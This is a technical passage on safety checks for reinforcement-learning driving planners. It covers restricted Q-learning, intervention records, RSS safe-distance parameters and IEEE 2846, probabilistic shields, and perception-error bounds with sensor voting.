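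On a motorway, the upper route might be overtaking one last lorry before an exit. If the car can return to the exit lane only by cutting in at an unsafe distance, overtaking is worth much less than ordinary Q-learning would estimate.

The restricted problem is an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions in some states, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem still applies to a look-up table, under the same demanding conditions. In larger versions of the example, Kalweit and colleagues compared the restricted update with Q-learning that received a reward of −∞ for entering an unsafe state. The restricted update needed 25% fewer samples with one distracting branch and up to 90% fewer with ten, because the planner did not have to learn by experience which branches were closed.

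They also applied the update to a deep Q-network for motorway lane changes. In the SUMO traffic simulator, it outperformed crash penalties, masking only during driving, and Lagrangian methods, which adjust the weight of a penalty automatically. Because the update can use stored experience, they also trained a network on 147 hours of overhead recordings of German motorways, without having it drive on a real road during training.

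Under the 2017 check, some states have no cautious command, so all their Q-values are −∞. Putting that into the update would ruin the estimates for the preceding states. The maximum has to include the value of the fallback manoeuvre, since that is what the car would do.

### What to record when the check intervenes

With masking, the car always carries out the action the planner chose. With replacement or projection, the car may perform a different action from the one the planner proposed, so training has to keep track of both.

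Suppose the gap ahead is short. Braking is worth 6 and holding speed, which the check allows, is worth 5. The planner proposes to accelerate, and the check substitutes braking. The developer can record this in several ways:

- **As acceleration.** The planner learns that accelerating is worth 6, the same as braking, and small errors will decide which of the two it proposes. The value is correct for a car with this check, but quite wrong for a car without it.
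- **As braking.** The record is accurate, but the planner gets no information about accelerating in this state. A neural network will fill in a value from similar states, perhaps ones with an open road, and may go on proposing to accelerate.
- **As acceleration, with a penalty.** If each intervention costs 2, accelerating is worth 4, and the planner has a reason to choose braking itself.
- **As both.** The developer stores one record for braking and a penalized one for acceleration.

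In Krasowski and colleagues' drone experiments, the single record with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the recorded action is less like one the planner would have chosen. The effect was prominent with PPO, a policy-gradient method that assumes its data come from the current policy. Q-learning doesn't assume this, so recording the executed action should do less harm with it.

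The intervention penalty also avoids much of the variance problem, because interventions are far more common than crashes and a modest penalty is therefore enough to affect learning. The check still prevents the crash if the planner doesn't learn from the penalty.

### Q-networks under distance rules

To train a Q-network under RSS, a developer would treat the cautious commands as the safe actions in the restricted update. The 2017 paper did not report training such a network. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes two earlier studies that combined RSS with reinforcement learning. One used RSS to build a safety mask for both training and testing, but focused more on choosing manoeuvres than on planning the motion. The other also used lane-changing models.

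*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019) trains a deep Q-network under a similar but simpler rule, in which the planner must keep a minimum gap that depends on the relative speed of the other vehicle. RSS uses both speeds, so its minimum gap can change even when the relative speed stays the same. With the earlier values, RSS requires 41.8 m when both cars travel at 30 m/s but 10.1 m when both travel at 10 m/s.

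The 2019 design adds a second check, a recurrent neural network that predicts the next few states and rejects an action if any of them contains an accident. The network learns from the driving history of a planner trained without it. It is meant to catch dangerous behaviour by other drivers that a fixed gap would miss, and to speed up learning. But a learned predictor can be wrong, so this check can't support a proof like the one for RSS.

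*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2023) compares a deep Q-network with and without a filter written as logical rules. Both versions trained for 1,500 episodes on an 840 m track, and an episode ended early if the car crashed or left the legal lanes. The filtered version explored more safely and learned faster. The faster learning is partly to be expected, because a car that avoids an early crash gets to practise on more of the track.

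### Crashes and speed in simulation

*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2025) tested a safety check on cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The cars learned by a multi-agent policy-gradient method. Five times a second, each car chose to move left, move right, keep its lane, speed up or slow down.

The check runs 15 times a second. For speed it uses projection, making the smallest change that keeps the car at least half a second behind the one in front, assuming worst-case acceleration by the other car. For steering it uses replacement. If the gaps in the target lane are too short, the car follows its current lane instead, turning back even if it is already halfway across.

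Hegde and Bouroche trained planners with and without the check for up to 20,000 episodes, then evaluated the best ones over 100 new episodes:

| Planner | Traffic | Training episodes to best policy | Average speed | Mean crash count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | Light | 13,200 | 28.36 m/s | 0 |
| Without the check | Light | 19,800 | 27.70 m/s | 6.3 |
| With the check | Moderate | 16,200 | 26.54 m/s | 0 |
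| Without the check | Moderate | 18,400 | 27.32 m/s | 5 |

The check eliminated the crashes with little loss of speed, and in light traffic the cars were slightly faster with it. It also shortened training. However, zero crashes in 100 episodes is statistically compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%, so any stronger claim has to rest on a mathematical proof about the check.

That mathematics depends on favourable conditions, in which every vehicle is automated and shares its position and speed with the others without delay or loss. A half-second gap at 28 m/s is 14 m, whereas RSS with the earlier values would require 37.9 m. The optimizer also contains a slack term that lets it break the distance rule, with a large penalty, when it can't find a speed that satisfies the rule. Hegde and Bouroche do not report how often the check intervened, so the low crash count could be due to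 planners that drive safely or to frequent intervention by the check.

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, studied a similar merge in mixed traffic, with about half the vehicles driven by models of human drivers. Their method puts the safety constraint in the training, with no check while the cars drive. It estimates each car's average safety cost, based on collisions and short times to collision, and accepts a change to the policy only if the estimate stays within a limit. It also works out which cars are responsible for avoidable risk and requires larger corrections from them. The final policies gave these results over three sets of 100 episodes at each traffic density:

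| Traffic density | Crashes with *CARGO* | Fewest crashes with another method | Successful merges with *CARGO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.00% | 2.33% | 88.00% |
| Medium | 2.67% | 5.67% | 50.67% |
| High | 4.67% | 10.67% | 31.00% |

*CARGO* had the fewest crashes at every density, and the training constraint seems to be part of the reason. In dense traffic, the crash rate rose to 14.33% when Teng and colleagues removed both the constraint and the assignment of responsibility. When they kept the constraint and gave all cars equal responsibility, the crash rate was 6.67%, but average speed fell from 21.97 to 13.90 m/s.

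One crash per 21 episodes is still far too many for a real road. The constraint limits an average cost, so it still allows rare crashes, as a penalty does. In dense traffic, about 64% of episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge. The two studies used different traffic and measures of success, so their crash figures don't show how *CARGO* would compare with the 2025 check in the same traffic. A car could use both methods together.

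### Relying on the check

A planner that trains with a safety check may never learn to avoid danger on its own. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, saw signs of this in a lane-keeping task in TORCS, a racing simulator. One planner trained with a shield that rejects actions leading outside a precomputed set of safe states. The planner stayed on the road but often let momentum carry the car very close to the right-hand edge. They believe it was using the shield as a "crutch" instead of learning what its actions did. In the video game FlappyBird, the same kind of shield blocked every unsafe action, but the planner failed to learn the game.

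Politowicz and colleagues also blame the records, because this shield credited the reward to the action the planner had proposed. Their own method credits the executed action. In the lane-keeping task, once the car is more than halfway from the centre to the nearer edge, their method blocks any turn towards that edge and steers the other way. The planner trained this way learned the task in 40 episodes and drove better. But it could steer continuously, while the planner with the older shield had only five steering actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the records. The crutch explanation is an interpretation of how the car drove, since they did not test the planner without the shield.

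Neither Hegde and Bouroche nor Politowicz and colleagues tested a trained planner after removing its check, but there are good reasons to expect that it would sometimes choose dangerous actions. Under masking, the planner never tries the blocked actions, so nothing corrects its Q-values for them. Without the check, the planner takes the maximum over all actions, so it can choose a previously blocked action whose Q-value is too high. If the check instead replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, but training records the action the planner proposed, the Q-values for dangerous actions are systematically wrong because they describe the safe substitutes.

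Removing the check also removes the safety theorem's guarantee. But a planner's dependence on the check matters even while the check is running, whenever the rules do not cover a situation or another driver exceeds the assumed limits.

Some unsafe experience could therefore be useful in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody. Krasowski and colleagues note that unprotected learners may learn more about their surroundings by trying unsafe actions. *DRNet* includes some experience collected without its mask so that the planner meets a wider range of situations. This slows learning, and the Q-values must still use the restricted maximum for the planner to make good decisions once the check is back.

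Developers can measure how much the trained planner depends on the safety check by running it in simulation with the check switched on, then repeating the same traffic situations with the check only recording what it would have blocked. If crashes are rare in both runs, the planner has learned to avoid danger in those situations. If crashes appear only in the second run, the check was preventing them in the first. With masking, the planner's final choice always passes the check, so the intervention count should include every decision in which the check blocked the action with the highest Q-value.

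## Choosing the worst-case assumptions

RSS provides formulas for safe distances, but someone has to choose the values that go into them: how hard the car ahead might brake, how long the autonomous car takes to respond and how hard it will then brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If a_max,brake, the assumed limit on the front car's braking, is very large, few real drivers will exceed it, but the autonomous car will drive extremely defensively. The rear car can't look up the right value, because it has no information about the front car's brakes.

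### The cost of caution in road space

In the earlier example, the safe distance was 41.8 m for two cars travelling at 30 m/s, assuming a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² during that time, and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The table below changes one value at a time. A car at 30 m/s covers 108,000 m in an hour, so if every car is 4.5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance d, 108,000/(d + 4.5) cars an hour can pass a given point in one lane.

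| Change to the example | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 m | 2,330 |
| No acceleration during the response time | 33.8 m | 2,820 |
| a_max,brake = 10 m/s² | 53.1 m | 1,880 |
| ρ = 1 s | 66.0 m | 1,530 |
| a_min,brake = 4 m/s² | 83.2 m | 1,230 |
| a_max,brake unbounded | 98.1 m | 1,050 |

Assuming gentler braking by the rear car nearly halves the lane's capacity. Doubling the response time adds 24.2 m to the safe following distance. This is more than the 15 m the car would cover in the extra half-second at a steady 30 m/s, because the car also accelerates for longer and must then brake from a higher speed.

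These capacities are upper limits, because real traffic includes lorries, lane changes and drivers who leave more than the minimum gap. The run-time check lowers capacity slightly further, from 2,330 to 2,190 cars an hour, because it passes a command to hold 30 m/s only when the gap is at least 44.8 m. Driving more slowly can recover some capacity. With a_min,brake at 4 m/s², a lane carries about 1,790 cars an hour at 10 m/s, against 1,230 at 30 m/s, but each journey takes three times as long.

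Intel suggests more cautious defaults for its RSS library, with a response time of 1 s for the autonomous car, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and minimum and maximum braking of 4 and 8 m/s². The two braking values come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. At 30 m/s, these defaults give a safe distance of 115.8 m and a capacity of about 900 cars an hour. Intel warns that a car with a wide spread between its minimum and maximum braking values cannot take part in dense traffic. It also notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so 8 m/s² is not a physical limit.

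Intel calculates that at a city speed of 50 km/h, with a two-second response time, raising the assumed acceleration from zero to 4 m/s² doubles the safe distance from 40 m to about 80 m. Drivers in Germany commonly leave half the speedometer reading in metres, which would be 25 m. To reduce the safe distance, Intel suggests a rule that cars may accelerate only up to the speed limit. It decided against allowing a shorter distance whenever no acceleration is planned, because the car might still gain speed downhill and, if the formulas became law, the distance would apply regardless of the plan.

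Caution causes delays at junctions. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* simulated a junction without signals and found an average delay of about 20 seconds under an RSS strategy, even with only 200 vehicles per lane per hour. As demand rose from 400 to 800, throughput hardly changed, because the junction was already blocked. Better parameters would probably not remove the whole delay, because RSS doesn't specify the order of priority when several cars arrive together. A strategy in which the vehicles communicated and had a clear order of priority did better.

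### A crash that the proof allows

Suppose the rear car keeps exactly 41.8 m behind the front car, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8 m/s².

1. The front car stops after three seconds and 45 m. The rear car therefore has 41.8 + 45 = 86.8 m before it reaches the front car's bumper.
2. The rear car accelerates for half a second, as the rules allow. It covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s, with 71.4 m left.
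3. Braking from 31.5 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 82.7 m, which is about 11.25 m too far.
4. At the moment of impact the rear car is still travelling at √(2 × 6 × 11.25) = 11.6 m/s, or 42 km/h.

The proof was correct, because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less. Under RSS, the front driver would also be at fault for braking harder than that, even if he was braking for a child who had run into the road. That is hard to defend, because an ordinary modern car can brake at more than 8 m/s².

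Exceeding a limit does not always cause a crash, because the other parameters leave some margin. If the rear car had braked at 7 m/s² instead of 6, it would have stopped about half a metre short of the car in front. The rules permit this harder braking, and a well-designed car would use it if it could. Holding a steady speed during the response time would not have prevented the crash by itself, but it would have lowered the impact speed to 6.2 m/s.

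A car can stop more abruptly than any brakes could make it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* rules out the case where a comet brings the front car to a sudden halt, and argues that nobody would hold the car behind responsible. But a front car that hits a stationary lorry also stops almost at once, and this happens on motorways. Only the unbounded row of the table (98.1 m) covers this case.

### Fitting the values to real traffic

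One way to choose the parameters is to measure how people drive. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* fits them to naturalistic driving data (records of ordinary traffic), using an optimization method that relies little on data from collisions or near-collisions. Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project that similarly aims to find representative values for a set of safety measures in existing American driving data. Mobileye is a member of the institute that runs the project. Naumann and colleagues (2021) analysed the parameters for car-following on German motorways, and *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) did so for overtaking. Overtaking may need different values from steady following because the car has to move into a gap in front of another vehicle.

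Evidence on how well RSS matches human driving is mixed. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* translated the rules into signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and checked them on selected scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. Violations were not frequent with the chosen vehicle parameters and response times. *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* (Ahn and Kim, 2022) found from naturalistic data that RSS can affect traffic flow by requiring more space than is needed for safety. The two results are compatible, since a few selected scenarios with favourable parameters may contain mostly drivers who already leave enough room. Some of the extra space is deliberate, to allow for an emergency stop that most drives never include.

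Fitting is difficult because different combinations of values can produce the same distance. At 30 m/s, a response time of 0.3 s with braking of 5.37 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 s with braking of 6 m/s² both give 41.8 m. At 10 m/s, the first pair gives 7.9 m and the second 10.1 m, so the data must cover a range of speeds to distinguish them.

A more basic problem is that following distances show what drivers accept, which may not be safe. Suppose many drivers follow one second apart, or 30 m at this speed. To make that gap compliant without changing the other values, the analyst would have to assume that the rear car brakes at 7 m/s². The fitted model would then classify the tailgating it was fitted to as compliant, and it would protect a car only if that car could actually brake that hard.

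Ordinary traffic also contains little information about the most important limit, a_max,brake, because drivers seldom brake as hard as they can. If 1,000 hours of recordings contain no braking above 8 m/s², such braking could still occur as often as once in about 330 hours, at 95% confidence. Calibration is therefore much better at fitting RSS to normal traffic than at establishing how rarely its assumptions will fail.

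### Friction, slopes and worn brakes

Koopman and colleagues object that no single set of values describes real roads. This criticism comes from inside the project, since Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the research and employed one of the three researchers.

A car's greatest braking force is the coefficient of friction μ times the force pressing the car onto the road, and μ depends on both the tyres and the surface. Suppose rain halves μ for both cars in the example, so that the rear car brakes at 3 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The safe distance rises from 41.8 m to 68.3 m. If only the rear car loses half its grip, the distance rises to 124.5 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how this could happen in snow, when the front car brakes in a cleared wheel track and the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

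Downhill slopes and bends also reduce braking. Gravity pulls against the brakes on a descent, so if grip limits the rear car to 6 m/s² on level road, it can brake at only about 5 m/s² on a 10% downhill slope. The safe distance is then about 50 m if the front car is on the same slope, and 58 m if the front car has already reached level road. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car. A car with 6 m/s² of grip that takes a curve of 300 m radius at 30 m/s uses 3 m/s² sideways, which leaves 5.2 m/s² for braking.

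Nor can the car know the condition of every vehicle. The one in front may have better tyres or brakes than the factory fitted, and even the strength of the driver's leg affects how hard it stops. The autonomous car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and its tyres cold. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a range of braking abilities, in units of g (9.8 m/s²). A selection shows the spread:

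| Front car's braking | Rear car: 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car: 0.4–0.5 g | Rear car: 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 m | 5.2 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 70.3 m | 40.5 m |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 m | 102.2 m | 72.4 m |

The left-hand column describes a rear car on ice. A car that always allowed for the worst entry would leave a 727 m gap even on a dry summer day, which other road users would not tolerate.

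Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed RSS, allow different parameter values for wet roads, ice and snow. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) presents this adjustability as a strength because the parameters can follow local social expectations. That makes the model easier to deploy, but cars in two cities could then have the same proof and quite different levels of risk.

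Koopman and colleagues propose a more systematic solution. They start with the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it was designed for, and divide it into many small regions called micro-ODDs, such as a flat dry motorway or an icy hill. Each region has firm limits on friction, slope and other quantities, and engineers prove safety separately for each one using its worst values. While driving, the car estimates which region it is in and applies that region's safety distances. The estimate can use indirect evidence. For example, a child is more likely to run into the street after a ball rolls into it, and a bridge in near-freezing weather may be icy even if the car has detected no ice.

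This confines the uncertainty to whether the car has chosen the right region. Koopman and colleagues prefer it to putting probability distributions into the RSS formulas, which they think would cancel much of the benefit of a proof. But the overall guarantee is still only as reliable as the choice of region, and they leave the full mathematics of that choice to future work. The values must also hold for the whole manoeuvre. The rear car in the example needs 98 m to stop, so its values must already account for a patch of ice 80 m ahead.

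Their remaining objection is that the original formula misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. This can be fixed with mathematics alone. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* generalizes the correction so that engineers can calculate a minimum distance for any way of controlling the rear car. If the real controller is too complicated to analyse, they can use a simpler function that bounds it.

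### What IEEE 2846 fixes and leaves open

The main industry standard, IEEE 2846, specifies what a safety model must make assumptions about but leaves the values to the developer. According to an overview of the draft (IEEE, 2022), it covers common situations such as following another road user, passing one closely, meeting oncoming traffic and crossing a junction with a blocked view. For each situation, it lists the quantities that need a bound. When one car follows another, its safety model must assume a maximum for the leader's braking. If there is also a vehicle behind, the model needs a maximum for that vehicle's acceleration and response time, and a minimum for its braking.

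The assumptions must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the overview defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It gives no minimum rate. Braking at 10 m/s² could well qualify, so a developer who chose 8 m/s² would need a good argument. The overview describes ways to verify that a model takes the assumptions into account, including formal methods, simulation and road tests, but the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for any situation.

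According to the IEEE overview, only two regulatory rules gave numbers for these assumptions when it was written. Germany allowed an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which increases the safe distance in the example from 41.8 m to 53.1 m. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so the rear car's braking at 6 m/s² would count as one.

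A companion review of 30 technical documents gives developers a wide range of pedestrian speeds to choose from. Average speeds at crossings are between 1.5 and 1.93 m/s, while the maximum for someone running across a junction is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A car that allowed for that maximum everywhere could hardly move through a town.

IEEE lists the 2022 edition of IEEE 2846 as the active standard, with an amendment, 2846a-2025. In May 2026 the approved draft of the amendment was on sale, and IEEE expected to issue the formal version that summer. IEEE 3321, a separate recommended practice published in April 2025, goes further towards supplying the missing numbers by describing how to find and validate values for a given situation and update them as the situation develops. IEEE states that neither standard guarantees the safety of the whole system, and 2846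 excludes errors in perception and prediction.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the values to come from discussion with regulators, but companies have done most of this work. In May 2026 the working group's eight voting members included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye. Agencies such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attended as observers. A car can therefore follow the standard using assumptions its own developer chose.

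### Learning the limits and the shares of responsibility

Some researchers prefer to learn what to expect of other drivers rather than fix a worst case. A modest way to do this is to keep the RSS formulas and learn their inputs. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting how road users will move, uses their past trajectories to infer limits on their acceleration, braking and sideways movement, so the values can vary with weather, vehicle type and driving style. This should suit prediction, but it is a weak basis for a worst-case proof, because a driver's gentle braking over the last few seconds doesn't show how hard they could brake.

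Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, change the form of the assumption. They start from a control barrier function h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The system stays safe if h never falls too fast, and the permitted rate α(h) shrinks to zero at the boundary. With two cars, both drivers' commands affect h. A worst-case filter makes the autonomous car compensate for anything the other driver might do. Cosner and colleagues instead divide the work, so that car i must satisfy

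c_i + ½ (α(h) + f) − γ_i ≥ 0

Here c_i is the effect of car i's command on the rate of change of h, f is the rate of change without any commands, and γ_i is car i's extra share of responsibility. The shares must add up to zero or more, so adding the two cars' conditions gives the original safety condition, c_1 + c_2 + f ≥ −α(h).

Suppose α(h) + f = −4, so the two commands together must contribute at least 4. If the cars share this equally, each contributes 2. If the rear car has γ = 2 and the front car has γ = −2, the rear car must contribute all 4 and the front car nothing, which resembles the ordinary rule about rear-end collisions. But if the front car brakes and contributes −1, the total is only 3 and the safety theorem no longer applies.

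The shares depend on the scene, and Cosner and colleagues learn them from human driving by looking for the smallest shares under which the recorded drivers met their conditions. To make this practical, they replace the strict conditions with penalties, so the learned shares may not satisfy the conditions everywhere. The data are also ambiguous, because a driver who leaves a large gap may be fulfilling a duty or may prefer the space. Cosner and colleagues tested the method on real driving data, both for controlling a car and for analysing unsafe driving afterwards.

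With learned assumptions, the car doesn't have to prepare for the worst from everyone, but the theorem holds only if every driver meets a share that he has never seen and that a learning algorithm inferred from other people's behaviour. A regulator can examine a limit such as 8 m/s² and object to it. A learned function of the entire scene is much harder to inspect, and it may reproduce bad habits in the data.

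### Bounding the probability of harm

A shield can also allow some risk while guaranteeing that the probability of harm stays below a chosen threshold. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study how to do this in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states and known probabilities for what follows each action. A classical shield blocks every action that could later lead to harm, however unlikely, so it may block most actions. The usual probabilistic alternative, the δ-shield, blocks an action only if it raises the probability of harm too far above the lowest achievable level.

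Heck and colleagues show that δ-shields do not guarantee a limit on total risk, because they assess each action separately and small risks can accumulate. If a shield permits an extra risk of 0.01% at each decision, a planner that takes that full risk a thousand times has a 9.5% chance of causing harm.

They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on risk and never interfere with a planner that meets the limit. In their example, the system enters one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and a harmful one, and the permitted probability of harm is 0.5. A planner that chooses the harmful action in only one state meets the limit, but one that chooses it in both is certain to cause harm. The shield observes only the state that occurred, so it can't distinguish these planners when it first observes a harmful choice. To guarantee the limit, it must sometimes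 block a planner that meets it.

A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths it doesn't observe, and in the experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. Heck and colleagues also build shields step by step from records of past states and choices. These shields keep a strict limit on risk and become more permissive as the records grow, but they can need many records.

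Like the 2017 check, such a shield works with any planner. Unlike RSS, it requires a probability for each kind of behaviour, including braking at 10 m/s². The calibration studies suggest that the probability of such hard braking is difficult to obtain. If the true probability is ten times the assumed one, the real risk may be about ten times the guaranteed limit. The limit also has to suit the size of the fleet. A limit of one harmful event per million trips would permit an average of one a day in a fleet that makes a million trips daily.

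## Allowing for errors in perception

The safety theorem for the run-time check assumes that the car's description of the scene is correct. If the sensing system fails to detect a stationary lorry, the check can pass a command that drives the car into it. As Koopman and colleagues point out, the RSS equations need correct measurements as well as the right physics.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing mistake: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, measuring a position or speed wrongly, and misinterpreting an object, for example by getting a traffic light's colour wrong. They judge every mistake by its effect on the driving. Some only make the ride less comfortable, while others stop the safety check from working.

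### Judging perception by lost Q-value

Let s be the true scene and ŝ the sensing system's description of it. The planner chooses π(ŝ), the action with the highest Q-value in the scene as described. The sensing system is accurate to within ε if

Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

Both values are for the true scene, so the condition limits how much value the planner loses because of perception errors. Suppose that overtaking a lorry has a true value of 4.22 and staying behind it has a true value of 4.1. If a sensing error makes the planner stay behind, the loss is 0.12. This is acceptable with ε = 0.2, however badly the system measured the lorry's position.

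No sensing system will meet the condition every time, so the definition allows a system to fail with a small probability δ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such a system "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a term from learning theory. A designer can set several pairs of ε and δ, for instance to allow mild losses fairly often and severe ones almost never.

The probabilities refer to scenes recorded by human drivers, so engineers can test each new version of the software on stored data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the autonomous car's own driving style would change the mix of scenes only slightly. They also note that the condition is stricter than comfort requires, since passengers will not notice if the system detects a slower car 100 m ahead a tenth of a second late.

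However, the condition is only as reliable as the Q-function. If the planner has learned too low a value for braking near cyclists, overlooking a cyclist will appear to be a minor error.

### A 5 m error at 150 m

Suppose an autonomous car is travelling at 30 m/s and another car has stopped 150 m ahead. If the stopped car is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the autonomous car must brake at 30²/(2 × 150) = 3 m/s² or more. If the stopped car is at the side of the road, the autonomous car does not need to brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 m apart, which is about 3% of the distance. A relative error of 3% is usually considered small, but here it changes whether the car must brake hard.

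Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure errors relative to the lane, because affordable sensors can't locate a car 150 m away to within 10 cm, which makes a small absolute error an unrealistic requirement. They express the sideways error as a fraction of the lane's width and the lengthwise error as a fraction of the distance to the car. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a sideways error of 5 m is 1.4 lane widths, which is serious. A lengthwise error of 5 m is only 3% of the distance and matters little, since stopping in 145 m requires braking at 3.1 m/s² instead of the 3 m/s² needed to stop in 150 m.

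They then assume that an error of size d, in these units, changes any Q-value by at most L × d. According to their lemma, a system whose errors stay below ε/L with probability 1 − δ satisfies the PAC condition. The lemma is missing a factor of two, because errors can lower the apparent value of the best action and raise that of a worse one by ε each, so the chosen action can be worse than the best by 2ε. Halving the permitted error fixes this.

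The assumption about Q also means the condition applies only to comfort. The 2017 check gives a value of −∞ to every command that is not cautious, so a tiny measurement error near the limit can change a value from finite to −∞. No constant L can bound such a jump, so safety needs a separate argument.

### Misses and ghosts

A safety-critical miss occurs when a situation is dangerous in the RSS sense but the sensing system classifies it as non-dangerous, so the car doesn't begin its proper response. A safety-critical ghost occurs when the system reports danger where there is none. The car may then brake hard and be hit from behind.

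Misses usually come from overlooked objects, but a wrong measurement can also cause one. With the values from the earlier examples, two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of 41.8 m. If the front car is measured at 30 m/s but is actually travelling at 28 m/s, the safe distance is 49.1 m, and a gap of 45 m would wrongly be judged safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, since the planner normally keeps a longer gap. At 60 m, the same speed error would be harmless even combined with a 10% error in distance.

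### Three systems and a majority vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the probability of an accident from a sensing mistake to be no more than 10^−9 per hour. Testing a single system to that standard would take over a billion hours of driving. They therefore propose three systems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each system decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

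Suppose each system has a miss with probability at most p, and a ghost with probability at most p. The failures need not be fully independent, but for any two systems i and j, the paper assumes that

P(i and j both miss) ≤ c × P(i misses) × P(j misses)

and the same for ghosts. Independent failures satisfy this with c = 1, and a larger c allows them to coincide more often. The bound follows in four steps:

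1. The majority misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it.
2. Any given pair of systems misses it with probability at most cp².
3. There are three pairs, so the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp².
4. The same reasoning gives 3cp² for ghosts, and the total is at most 6cp².

With p = 10^−5 and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10^−10, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that engineers can test each system separately on around 10^5 examples instead of 10^9. But the bound exceeds the target once c is greater than about 1.7.

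Mobileye still uses this argument, now with two subsystems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Its safety methodology page treats the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that this design needs tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a design that merges the sensor data first. Two subsystems can't form a majority, though. If the car brakes whenever either one reports danger, the probability of a miss is at most cp², but the probability of a ghost can be as high as 2p.

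Voting also fails when the question has no yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane runs. For these cases, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of Mobileye slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, proposes a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's answer otherwise. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail, as when the guardian accepts a wrong answer or the primary and the fallback are both wrong. The error rate is again proportional to the square of the individual failure rate if the failures are independent.

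### What 100,000 samples can establish

Suppose engineers run all three systems on the same 10^5 samples and no two ever fail together. If an event doesn't occur in n samples, its rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which here is 3 × 10^−5. To keep c below 1.7 with p = 10^−5, each pair must fail together at a rate below 1.7 × 10^−10. The bound from the test is about 180,000 times too high to show this.

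The samples don't rule out complete dependence. If the three systems always failed together, the joint failure rate would be 10^−5, which is below the limit of 3 × 10^−5. Then c would be 100,000, and misses and ghosts together would have a probability of 2 × 10^−5, or 20,000 times the target. Confirming directly that c is small enough would take about 1.8 × 10^10 samples without a joint failure, more than the 10^9 that the vote was meant to avoid.

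The paper is also unclear about units, because it mentions 10^5 examples in one place and 10^5 hours in another. If p is the probability of failure per decision and the car makes ten decisions a second, a total of 6 × 10^−10 per decision could add up to 2 × 10^−5 per hour. The bound meets the hourly target only if p is also an hourly rate.

The value of c must therefore come from an argument about what causes perception errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it and lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, so the two seldom make the same kind of mistake. They also expect the affected systems to slow the car in fog, so a needless emergency stop would do little harm.

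These are good reasons to expect a fairly small c, but a limit of 1.7 is very strict. Suppose two systems fail only in a fraction f of driving conditions, and fail independently within that fraction. Each system's failure rate in those conditions is p/f, so they fail together at an overall rate of f × (p/f)² = p²/f, and c = 1/f. If all failures happen in the most difficult 1% of conditions, c is 100 and the bound is about 60 times the target. Even if failures were spread over half of all driving, c would be 2, which is above the limit.

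### Evidence on shared causes

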